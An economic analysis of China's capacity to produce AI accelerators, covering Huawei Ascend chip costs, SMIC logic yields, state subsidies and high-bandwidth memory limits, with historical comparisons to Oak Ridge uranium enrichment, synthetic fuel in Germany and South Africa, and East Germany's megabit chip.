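| Part | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
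|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $500 | $3,200 |
| HBM | $2,700 | $10,800 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | $2,200 |
| Board, power delivery and testing | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| **Total** | **$5,800** | **$17,700** |

The favourable case assumes a $10,000 wafer and a 35% die yield, and the unfavourable case assumes a $24,000 wafer and a 13% yield. Both include the cost of logic and memory lost when packages fail. The last two parts use the B200's costs, with the packaging cost doubled in the unfavourable case. These costs may be too high for the smaller Ascend, but Chinese packaging firms may also be less efficient than TSMC.

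### Why a poor yield can still pay

Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT when it compared Huawei with Nvidia, because no authoritative figure existed. Newer reports differ widely. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites Reuters sources who put the price of a 950DT card above 250,000 yuan ($37,255), up 20–50% in two months. If memory explained the whole increase, its price would have risen by $43–86 per gigabyte, so assuming $60 per gigabyte may not be extreme.

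Large customers may pay much less. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values DeepSeek's reported order of 160,000 chips at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. At that price, Huawei would make a large profit in the favourable case and a small loss in the unfavourable one. Getting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the international price would save Huawei $8,100 per chip, compared with $2,000 from raising the die yield from 13% to 35%.

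At the September price, Huawei could cover the manufacturing cost even if only three of the 143 dies on each wafer worked and every other cost matched the unfavourable case. But at that yield, making a million H100e a year would take almost 140,000 wafers a month, seven times the lower estimate of China's advanced output.

The 910C reportedly became profitable at a far higher yield, 40%. Huawei also has to pay for chip design, software and staff. Those costs and the 910C's larger dies may explain part of the difference.

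Huawei has less room for waste on the 950PR, which uses cheaper memory. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026), a Reuters story from March, gives the chip's price as about 50,000 yuan ($6,900). Logic costing $3,200 would take almost half of that. The 950PR makes up half of Huawei's expected output. Wu reports in *Sources*, a Financial Times story, that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. That is an average of $8,000 per chip, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips.

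A maker of cheap phone chips could not afford these inefficiencies. The Helio G99, the budget processor that Ahmad and Wagner compared with Huawei's, measures about 29 mm² and goes into phones that sell for around $100. About 2,300 dies fit on a wafer. If the wafer costs $10,000 and nearly all the dies work, each working die costs a little over $4. If the wafer costs $24,000 and only half the dies work, each costs $21, and the extra $16 is about 16% of the phone's price. The same changes would add about $1,900 to the cost of a 950DT, or 5% of its September price.

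Competition matters as much as the size of the margin. A phone company can buy another chip made at TSMC, so a foundry with poor yields can't pass on its costs. American export rules keep Nvidia's best chips away from Chinese AI companies, so those companies have fewer alternatives when Huawei raises its prices.

### The bill for each target

Two million 950DTs, enough for a million H100e, would cost about $12–35 billion to make, of which the logic wafers would account for only $1–6.5 billion. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would cost $270–810 billion a year, or roughly 1–4% of China's GDP. That much extra demand would probably raise memory and equipment prices. A government might fairly easily ignore the cost of a national supply, but even a state with strong strategic motives would notice the cost of matching Nvidia.

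These figures also spread a factory's cost over five years, but its owner has to pay for the equipment before selling any wafers. SMIC spent $8.1 billion on capital projects in 2025, or 87% of its sales. Its operations brought in only $3.2 billion in cash, according to Quartr's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International (981) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, so much of the money had to come from lenders, investors or savings.

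When machines are scarce, scrapped chips also cost more than the wafer's price suggests. If the yield falls from 35% to 13%, each wafer produces about 7 finished accelerators instead of 20. At $16,000 each, the missing 13 would have sold for about $200,000, many times the price of the wafer. Huawei loses those sales only if it has enough memory for the extra accelerators.

Electricity adds less. At CloudMatrix's efficiency, a million H100e would draw about 1,320 MW more than the same computing power from Blackwells. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost about $930 million a year, or $460 per Ascend 950. Over five years, that comes to $2,300 per chip, more than the logic dies cost in most of the cases above.

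### How the state and customers share the cost

The Chinese state provides much of the capital. Its national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, has backed SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, according to unwire.hk (2025). A third fund started in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). This is almost six times SMIC's capital spending in 2025, but that money has to support the whole chip industry.

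Local governments invest too, often by taking stakes in individual factories. In the third quarter, 34% of SMIC's profit belonged to other shareholders in its partly owned subsidiaries. In a May 2026 filing, SMIC set out a plan to acquire state-financed assets from the Big Fund and four Beijing investment bodies, paying with new shares instead of cash.

China also supports chipmakers through tax relief, exempting some makers of 28nm and finer chips from corporate income tax for up to ten years. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) reports income tax of $101 million on a pre-tax profit of $1,065 million, or 9.5%, compared with China's standard rate of 25%. Some of the difference may come from investment gains that are taxed differently. Direct grants look small by comparison. The company's non-recurring items for the half-year include $20 million of government funding.

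The state also lowers the cost of using domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia (where DeepSeek plans its cluster) were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. At half price, electricity for CloudMatrix would cost 1.25 times as much as full-price electricity for the same computing power from Blackwell, down from 2.5 times. Reuters reported the same month that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

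Despite a government campaign, the big private technology firms were reluctant to buy the 910C in large numbers, according to BNN Bloomberg's story. They preferred the 950PR because it responds faster and works more easily with software written for Nvidia's chips. TechNode (2025) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on Ascends in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. This was partly because it had lost access to the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and because use of its own AI services was growing rapidly.

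These customers now bear much of the cost. Per dollar, a 950DT at the September price gives less than a sixth as much 4-bit arithmetic and about half as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia's B300 at Epoch AI's price of $40,000. Higher foundry prices also affect companies outside AI. SMIC raised some prices by about 10%, and Hua Hong's rose by an average of 10–15% in 2026, according to 第一财经's *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC raises wafer prices by about 10%* describes Chinese buyers as willing to pay more for long-term supply that trade disputes are less likely to interrupt.

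### Does SMIC ignore cost?

SMIC's results look like those of a commercial company in a strong market. Its third-quarter revenue rose 33.9% from a year earlier to a record $3.19 billion. Its operating profit doubled to $710 million, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 22.0% to 29.9%. Net profit for its shareholders more than doubled to $428 million, but was down 10.6% from the previous quarter because investment funds in which SMIC holds stakes lost value. SMIC expects to raise its average price by another 2–3% in the fourth quarter.

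But these profits don't show that SMIC makes money on its advanced lines. SMIC doesn't report results for those lines separately, and its co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited the record quarter to chips that support AI systems. These included power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). SMIC can make many of them on older processes with good yields, so it could be profitable overall while losing money on 7nm-class wafers.

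SMIC's results showed some sign of such losses at the end of 2025, when its gross margin fell to 19.2%. SMIC attributed the fall to depreciation of its new factories, but TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) cites a report in the Chinese outlet Sina that low 7nm yields were the larger cause. The margin has since recovered even though depreciation kept rising. Better yields might have contributed, but SMIC attributes the latest improvement to running its factories closer to capacity and selling a more profitable mix of products.

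The state's tolerance of cost is easier to see in SMIC's low return on capital. In the first half of 2026, SMIC's return on shareholders' equity was 3.1%, or 2.0% without one-off gains, which is about 4–6% annualized. To earn investors 10% a year, it would have needed roughly $1–1.5 billion more in annual profit. SMIC also put $1.3 billion into affiliated companies in the third quarter, more than it spent on its own capital projects, and did not name the recipients.

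Companies that disclose less, such as those in Huawei's network of chip factories, may have the heaviest losses. SMIC's licences to Hua Hong also suggest state direction, since a company concerned only with profit would have little reason to help a competitor.

For now SMIC can serve the state's aims and still make money, because customers want more wafers than it can supply. Zhao expects the shortage to be severe in 2027 and to last until at least mid-2028. If demand fell, or if Chinese companies could buy better foreign chips freely, SMIC would have to cut its prices or leave machines idle, and the government would need to cover more of the cost.

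## High-bandwidth memory as a limit on finished accelerators

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most expensive part of an Ascend 950DT, and China can't yet make enough of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, of which only 240,000 would use Chinese-made HBM.

### How HBM is built

To make HBM, the manufacturer etches narrow holes through each DRAM die and fills them with copper so that signals can travel vertically. It thins the dies to a few hundredths of a millimetre, stacks eight or twelve of them, and usually joins them with tiny solder bumps. Thousands of short connections then link the stack to the logic dies beside it.

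These connections largely determine how fast a chip can generate text. For a model with 100 billion weights of one byte each, the 950DT, at 4 terabytes a second, can produce 40 tokens a second for one user, while the 950PR, at 1.6 terabytes a second, can produce only 16.

Making HBM wastes a lot of silicon. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70% survive stacking, for an overall yield of about 25%. If an HBM die measures 120 mm², about 530 fit on a wafer, and the wafer yields about 16 good stacks of eight dies. The smaller version of the 950DT uses four such stacks, totalling 96 gigabytes. If 80% of packages survive assembly, one memory wafer is enough for 3.2 finished accelerators.

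At a 35% die yield, Huawei gets about 20 accelerators from each logic wafer and needs about six HBM wafers to supply their memory. Making a million H100e a year would take about 52,000 HBM wafers a month, compared with 8,250 logic wafers. The 144-gigabyte version needs more HBM wafers because its stacks have twelve dies. If each layer is as likely to fail as in the shorter stacks, the share of stacks that survive falls from 70% to 59%, and an HBM wafer supplies only 1.8 accelerators.

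### Huawei's output in 2026, by memory source

Epoch AI estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and matched that memory to the chips that could use it. The H100e figures in the rows below are calculated from the chips' arithmetic rates.

| Memory | Accelerator | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
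| Chinese HBM | 950DT, 96 GB | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT, 96 GB | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** |

The 950PR figure is Huawei's reported production plan, so half of the total is a target and not an independent estimate.

China's HBM stockpile dates from late 2024. The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China on December 2 and required full compliance by December 31. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in that month alone, and China collected about 13 million from all suppliers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts the roughly 7.6 million stacks Huawei had already used, including those lost in failed packages. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile instead, it would have enough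 left for only 150,000.

The other 150,000 910Cs use HBM smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the amount smuggled from the revenue of two Samsung distributors, which had risen sharply. It treated the excess revenue as sales of smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI starts from CXMT's forecast capacity at the end of each year and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. This method counts CXMT's forecast of 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 as about 90,000 wafers for the year, a quarter of what a full year at that rate would produce. Huawei gets 75% of the 90,000, plus all the output of XMC, a smaller maker assumed to produce a tenth as much as CXMT. That is 76,500 wafers, or about 245,000 accelerators at 3.2 per wafer, which closely matches Epoch AI's figure.

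### How reliable the estimate is

The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but the individual sources are much less certain.

Epoch AI may have overestimated the amount of smuggled memory, given the high grey-market price of HBM. If the distributors charged $60 per gigabyte instead of $15, the same revenue would represent a quarter as much memory, and Huawei's output would fall to about 1.3 million accelerators, or 760,000 H100e. But smugglers may also use routes that don't appear in these two companies' accounts. Wang and colleagues describe re-exports through third countries, and partly assembled modules from which Chinese firms recover the HBM.

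Chinese HBM also seems to be arriving late. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. The first 950DT cluster began operating that month, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The cluster cost about $150 million, enough for only about 4,000 chips at September's price. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) cites a brokerage's forecast that volume supply of the 950DT would begin at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

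If none of the 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM were finished in 2026, the total would fall by only 120,000 H100e. Such a delay would matter more in 2027, because Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026.

### How fast Chinese HBM could grow

Epoch AI takes its CXMT forecast from SemiAnalysis, whose June 2026 article by Wang and colleagues gives these figures:

| End of year | CXMT's total wafers a month | Wafers a month for HBM | HBM share |
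|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

One reason to expect faster growth is that forecasters have already raised their expectations for CXMT. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Nine months later, their firm expected CXMT to pass that level in 2028.

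CXMT could also move existing wafers to HBM sooner. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* cites a Korean report that CXMT was converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM. That would be 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, more than twice the forecast. Newsquawk also links CXMT's share sale to expanding HBM production, but Wang and colleagues found that the prospectus doesn't mention HBM and that nearly all the company's revenue comes from ordinary memory.

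CXMT has a commercial reason to move slowly into HBM. Wang and colleagues expect its 2026 revenue to exceed $50 billion, or about $13,500 per wafer. An HBM wafer with 16 good stacks would bring in only about $5,800 at $15 per gigabyte. Moving 100,000 wafers a month to HBM would therefore reduce sales by about $9 billion a year, and stacking would add costs. At $60 per gigabyte, the HBM wafer would bring in about $23,000 and the switch could pay for itself.

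A government that ignored cost could cover such a loss, and state investors already own more than 30% of CXMT. If all 100,000 wafers a month went to Huawei, they would provide enough memory for about 1.9 million H100e a year. Wang and colleagues already allow for some government pressure in their forecast, but they think that pressure could increase.

Equipment and yield are harder to fix with money. In 2025, Patel and colleagues found that CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary lines to HBM, but they expected it to get Japanese tools for etching holes through the dies and thought it could use older bonding machines at lower speed at little extra cost. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warns that the later assembly steps could limit supply even if CXMT made enough good dies.

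CXMT had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that it had not placed orders for mass production. At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E, the next generation. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that limited production would start within two months, at a yield of 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

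Huawei is also designing its own HBM. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) reports that the company will present a version at a conference in February 2027 with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as in the HBM4 standard. It's unclear whether this is the memory in the Ascend 950DT. *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026) notes that the conference requires measurements from real chips, but that a working chip may still be far from mass production.

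Yield could be a particular problem for this design. Huawei bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them up, so it can't leave out the bad dies. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, 59% of stacks would have five good dies, but if 70% worked, only 17% would.

### Using slower memory to read prompts

Huawei has partly avoided the HBM shortage by splitting inference between two kinds of chip. During inference, a model first reads the user's prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer, a stage called decode. Huawei's prefill chip, the 950PR, uses memory that the company calls HiBL 1.0 and describes as a low-cost HBM. Epoch AI thinks this memory is probably similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, because the chip's bandwidth is low and, in a purported photograph, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

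Slower memory does little harm in prefill because the model processes many tokens at once. The 950PR can perform 625 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Applying a one-byte weight to one token takes two operations, so the chip stays busy if it uses each weight on about 310 tokens before reading the next. A long prompt contains thousands of tokens. In decode, the model generates one token at a time for each user, so the chip would have to serve more than 300 users at once to stay busy. Reading each user's stored context would also take up bandwidth.

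The 950PR therefore works best alongside chips with faster memory, and has to send them the processed prompt over the network. If users send short prompts and want long answers, the prefill chips may often be idle. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for large-scale inference or for training leading models with modern reinforcement learning. Using the 950PR only for prefill partly addresses their concern about inference, but not their concern about training.

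For a state that mainly wants high total arithmetic throughput, slower memory is a more powerful workaround than Huawei's present plans suggest. Wang and colleagues estimate that an ordinary DRAM wafer gives more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer. At that rate, one wafer could supply about seven 950PRs. A million H100e a year, or about two million 950PRs, would take about 23,000 memory wafers a month, less than 7% of CXMT's expected capacity. The supply of logic dies would then be the tighter limit. But two million 950PRs would have only as much total memory bandwidth as 800,000 950DTs. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap through 2029 that the company plans to use slower memory more widely.

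### Taking the smaller total

An accelerator needs both logic and memory, so yearly output is the smaller of two totals:

finished accelerators = min(logic wafers × accelerators per logic wafer, usable memory ÷ memory per accelerator)

Stockpiled parts count towards either total only if they fit the chip. Huawei's old 16-gigabyte stacks, for example, fit the 910C but not the 950DT.

The table compares the two totals in H100e. The logic totals assume a 35% die yield and 80% packaging survival. The low case for 2026 uses 10,000 wafers a month, roughly what remains of the lower estimate of China's output after subtracting phone chips. The low case for 2028 uses Morgan Stanley's forecast of 18,000 AI wafers a month by 2027. The high cases assume that AI chips use all of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC, which is 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

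| Year | Logic-limited, low | Logic-limited, high | Memory-limited, Chinese HBM only | Memory-limited, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.2 million | 7.3 million | 0.12 million | 0.88 million |
| 2028 | 2.2 million | 9.7 million | About 1 million | Depends on smuggling and slower memory |

The memory-limited total is smaller in 2026, and also in 2028 if Huawei relies on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's 2028 figure assumes better yields. The total grows less than one might expect from CXMT's capacity, partly because newer chips need more memory. The coming Ascend 960DT has twice the arithmetic rate of the 950DT but 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller 950DT.

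In the low case, memory is the tighter limit in 2026 by only a narrow margin, and a poor logic yield could make logic the tighter limit instead. If only 13% of dies worked, the low logic totals would fall to about 450,000 H100e in 2026 and 810,000 in 2028, both below the memory limit. However, Chinese behaviour suggests that memory is the tighter constraint. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax its HBM controls in trade talks in 2025 but did not ask for lithography tools. CXMT is also starting HBM3E production even though most of what it makes is unusable.

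With enough extra memory, logic wafers would become the limit. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, it could produce about 11 million H100e. The memory alone would cost more than $40 billion, even at $15 per gigabyte. But at the yields used here, making that many chips would also take about 91,000 logic wafers a month, more than SMIC's advanced capacity in the high case.

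## Earlier cases of states paying for uneconomic production

Other countries accepted production as wasteful as CXMT's HBM before China did. During the Second World War, the United States separated uranium almost atom by atom. Germany, and later South Africa, made petrol from coal. In the 1980s, East Germany developed a memory chip that cost about a hundred times as much as its Japanese equivalent. The uranium and the petrol largely served their purpose, but the memory chip did not. Much of the difference depends on whether the state needed a fixed quantity, whether the rival product kept improving, whether the inputs were available at home, and whether a small output was useful.

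### Uranium for one bomb

In 1942, the US Army wanted enough uranium-235 for an atomic bomb. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and chemical methods can barely separate it from the rest. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kg of enriched uranium, of which roughly 50 kg was uranium-235.

The physicist Ernest Lawrence proposed separating the isotopes with a machine called a calutron. It sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply. The paths differ in radius by only about 0.6%, but that is enough to collect the two isotopes in separate pockets. As with electron-beam lithography, output depends on the beam current. A beam of 100 milliamps carries about 21 grams of uranium a day, including 0.15 grams of uranium-235. Even with no losses, one beam would take about 900 years to collect enough uranium-235 for one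 bomb.

So the Army built more than 1,000 calutrons at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Department of Energy's *Y-12 Beta-3 Racetracks* lists nine large Alpha groups of 96 calutron tanks each, and eight smaller Beta groups, which enriched the Alpha product further. If each of the 864 Alpha tanks had one 100-milliamp beam and lost nothing, they would collect 50 kg in a little over a year. Real calutrons wasted much of their uranium, but many had several beams.

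Planners expected a cheaper method, gaseous diffusion, to become available eventually. It forces uranium gas through barriers with tiny pores, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, an expert review had ranked diffusion ahead of Lawrence's calutrons. But nobody had yet made a good enough barrier, and the Army was in a hurry. Calutrons needed more materials, workers and electricity for each kilogram, but they worked, and the Army could start using the first ones while it built the rest. Lawrence had separated only micrograms when General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, chose the method at the end of 1942, according to Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Y-12 Plant*. Groves also skipped the pilot plant, and construction began in February 1943.

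The magnets needed more copper than the Army could get in wartime, so it borrowed silver from the Treasury and wound that into coils. Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant's *Our Hidden Past* puts the loan at 14,700 tons, worth $600 million. That was almost a third of the cost of the whole bomb programme, but Y-12 returned all except 67 tons after the war. Electronic tubes, generators and regulators remained scarce, according to Atomic Archive, and the government had no stockpile of those to borrow from.

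By 1945, the Army was feeding the calutrons uranium that other plants had already partly enriched, which made each beam far more productive. Y-12 supplied the enriched uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima that August. Gaseous diffusion then proved much cheaper, and the Army shut most of the calutrons by the end of 1946. The Soviet Union used magnetic separation more narrowly. From 1950, one plant took uranium that diffusion had enriched to 75% and raised it to 90% for a bomb test. The plant performed poorly, and within about a year the Soviets decided to convert it to separating lithium isotopes.

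### Petrol from coal in Germany

Germany had almost no oil but plenty of coal (Stranges, 1984, *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*). Importing petrol was cheaper than making it, but an enemy could cut off the imports in wartime. German chemists had developed two ways to make liquid fuel from coal. Hydrogenation reacts coal with hydrogen at high pressure. The Fischer–Tropsch process first turns coal into a gas, then uses a catalyst to convert the gas into liquid fuel.

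The Nazi government wanted large stocks of fuel "at any cost", according to ETHW's *Synthetic Fuels*, and in 1936 adopted a four-year plan to triple the output of conventional and synthetic fuels. Much of its support was legislation rather than money. By 1945, Germany had built twelve hydrogenation plants and nine Fischer–Tropsch plants. Hydrogenation grew much faster because it produced high-quality petrol that aircraft could use, according to Stranges in *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*.

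Hydrogenation was also cheaper. An expert told BIOS, a British intelligence body, after the war that it cost 24–25 pfennigs per kilogram of oil, compared with 32 for Fischer–Tropsch. At the official exchange rate of about 2.5 marks to the dollar, hydrogenation cost roughly 27 cents per US gallon of petrol. American drivers paid about 19 cents at the pump in 1939, including tax and the retailer's margin. The official rate overvalued the mark, so the true gap is uncertain, but German producers would have struggled without protection.

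Germany produced 6.18 million tons of oil in 1943, according to *Synthetic Fuels in Germany* (1946). Hydrogenation supplied 3.09 million tons and Fischer–Tropsch 0.37 million, together 56% of the total. These figures contradict the claim in *Between 'Artificial Economics' and the 'Discipline of the Market'* (Sparks, 2016), a history of South Africa's later programme, that German synthetic fuel never reached significant levels.

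*Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis* puts German synthetic fuel output for 1939–45 at 18 million tons from hydrogenation and 3 million from Fischer–Tropsch. At the costs given to BIOS, that fuel would have cost about 5.4 billion marks. High costs did not stop production, but output collapsed within months after Allied bombers began attacking the plants systematically in May 1944. The Potsdam Conference banned synthetic fuel production in 1945, partly because the Allies thought Germany had better uses for its coal.

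The United States tried hydrogenation after the war, but it could easily get ordinary oil. The Department of Energy's *Early Days of Coal Research* describes a government plant in Missouri that cost $10 million and could make 200 barrels a day. In 1949, its engineers claimed they could make petrol for as little as 1.6 cents a gallon before profits and taxes. By 1953, when the government closed it, the plant had produced 1.5 million gallons of petrol, about six months of full output, along with some other fuels.

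### South Africa's Sasol

South Africa also had coal but no oil. A mining company, Anglovaal, bought rights to the Fischer–Tropsch process in 1936, but the government refused its request for nearly £15 million. In 1942, H. J. van Eck, a state official who had worked on the project, pointed out that storing imported oil would be cheaper. The government still founded its own company, Sasol, in 1950. IISD's *Understanding the Role of Subsidies in South Africa's Coal-Based Liquid Fuel Sector* (2020) traces Sasol's creation to the oil embargo of the 1970s, but the archives Sparks used show that the project was decades older.

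Sasol's first plant started up in 1954 and had severe technical problems until the end of the decade, which might have led a private owner to give up. Etienne Rousseau, Sasol's managing director, wrote that oil from coal required "artificial economics and Government protection". The government taxed motorists to support the company and let it charge the price of imported petrol. It also protected Sasol's market around Johannesburg, far from the ports where foreign companies landed their fuel, and made those companies install Sasol's pumps in their filling stations.

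Even this government did not ignore cost completely. In 1960, oil was so cheap that the government shelved plans for a larger plant. That year, police killed 69 protesters at Sharpeville, and the threat of sanctions grew. Rousseau advised buying cheap oil and storing it instead of making more from coal. Meanwhile, Sasol moved into chemicals, which were worth more than the petrol its process made.

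The economics changed when oil prices rose sharply in 1973 and Arab exporters imposed an embargo. South Africa ordered a second plant, Sasol 2. After the Iranian revolution cut off its main source of oil in 1979, it ordered an exact copy, Sasol 3, at a cost of about R3.2 billion (then about $3.8 billion). The state could not pay for both plants alone, so it sold shares in Sasol to private investors.

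The CIA's *South Africa* (1985) gives the three plants a combined capacity of 104,000 barrels a day, about 40% of the country's liquid fuel needs. Sparks puts Sasol's share at about 30%, but for petrol alone. The three plants could make about 50% more fuel than all of Germany's synthetic plants made in 1943.

But stockpiling oil, van Eck's cheaper option, also worked. By 1985, South Africa had stored more than 230 million barrels of crude, equal to six years of output from the three Sasol plants. The CIA estimated that the country had spent about $2 billion on non-military stockpiles from 1960 to 1979, mostly on oil. That was about half the cost of Sasol 3. South Africa also kept buying oil secretly at premium prices. The plants partly complemented the stockpile because they could keep producing after it ran out.

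South Africa had its own coal, but according to the CIA it imported almost all its capital equipment, and West European contractors supplied much of its coal-to-oil technology. The agency thought South Africa could build a fourth plant in as little as two years by repeating the existing design, but that this might take longer without foreign help. It also judged that an effective embargo on capital equipment would eventually stop the country's economic growth. The actual embargo was mainly on oil, so South Africa could still buy the equipment to make a substitute.

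Sasol outlasted the sanctions, and the government subsidised its fuel whenever the world oil price fell below a set level, at first $23 a barrel. Oil & Gas Journal's *S. Africa to cut price protection for synfuel* (1995) reports that the level had fallen to $21.40 by the end of 1995, and that further cuts would cost Sasol about $930 million by mid-2000. This suggests that the protection was worth at least $200 million a year. Oil & Gas Journal's *Synthetic fuels aiding South Africa to advance its world energy role* reports that the level later fell to $18, at a time when coal and natural gas supplied 195,000 of the 450,000 barrels that South Africa used each day.

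### East Germany's megabit chip

East Germany exported machine tools, which by the 1970s needed better electronics to attract buyers. Western controls restricted the country's access to advanced chips and equipment. According to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014), a 1977 report to the ruling party's Central Committee estimated that the country was up to nine years behind the world's best in microelectronics. The state responded with industrial espionage and billions in research spending.

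In February 1986, East Germany's Politburo ordered the development of a one-megabit memory chip. The project built many of its own tools. According to Jungle World, two East German companies developed electron-beam writers, ion-beam etchers and other lithography equipment specially for it. Engineers had working samples by September 12, 1988, when they presented one to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. However, the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C* reports that employees had secretly swapped the original for a similar chip shortly before the ceremony.

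This was an impressive technical achievement for a country of fewer than 17 million people, but East Germany produced very few of the chips. Toshiba had been mass-producing one-megabit chips for two years and was developing a four-megabit chip. According to Marotz, each East German chip would have cost 100 times as much as Toshiba's. Trial production began only in 1989, as East German engineers were starting to plan a four-megabit chip. The next year, Germany reunified and East Germany's protected market disappeared.

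Falling world prices explain only part of the hundredfold difference. Even if the price of a one-megabit chip had halved every year, Toshiba's two-year lead would account for only a factor of four. The remaining factor of 25 probably came from poor yields, small volumes and the cost of developing so much equipment for one small country.

East Germany could make simpler chips in much larger numbers. In 1989, its biggest semiconductor factory, in Frankfurt an der Oder, produced 110 million integrated circuits, about 70% of the national total. Copying complete systems was also slow. In 1986, the state company Robotron began copying the MicroVAX II, an American computer launched the year before, but it did not start serial production until 1990.

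### Comparing the cases

| Case | Quantity needed | Rival product | Inputs | Value of a small output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Fixed for each bomb | The same isotope by any method | From home or allies | Very high once there was enough for one bomb |
| German fuel | Grew during the war | Improved slowly | Coal and plant equipment at home | Useful from the first ton |
| Sasol | Grew with the economy | Improved slowly | Coal at home, equipment mostly from abroad | Useful from the first barrel |
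| East German chip | Grew with demand for electronics | A new generation every few years | Many tools made at home | Low for an export industry |

How fast the rival product changed mattered more than where the equipment was made. The East German chip failed despite home production of equipment, while Sasol succeeded with foreign equipment. Sasol could recover from five years of malfunctions at its first plant because petrol had changed little by the time engineers fixed it. East Germany's engineers made a working chip in about half that time, but it was already becoming obsolete.

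A fixed need also limits total spending. The Army could pay a very high price for 50 kg of uranium-235 because it didn't have to keep increasing production at that price. Germany needed more fuel each year, and South Africa had to build two more plants to cover even 40% of its needs.

### What the cases suggest about AI chips

A minimum strategic supply of AI chips resembles Oak Ridge in some ways. If the Chinese government wants accelerators to run existing models for its army or ministries, it needs a limited number, and a better Nvidia chip doesn't make that work any harder. But a small output is more useful than it was at Oak Ridge, because ten thousand Ascends can run models for many officials, while a tenth of the uranium needed for a bomb can't make one.

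However, accelerators fail or become too inefficient to run, whereas uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years. If accelerators last five years, a cluster of 160,000 chips, the size DeepSeek reportedly plans, needs 32,000 replacements a year. At the yields assumed earlier, that takes about 135 logic wafers a month, less than 1% of even the lower estimate of China's advanced output. Replacing chips therefore makes a strategic supply more expensive but not impractical.

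Trying to match Nvidia is closer to the East German case. The target is Nvidia's output, which grows every year, and Nvidia's best chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Training a leading model falls between that case and building a bomb. It needs a minimum amount of computing, as a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, but the minimum for a model rises as competitors train larger ones.

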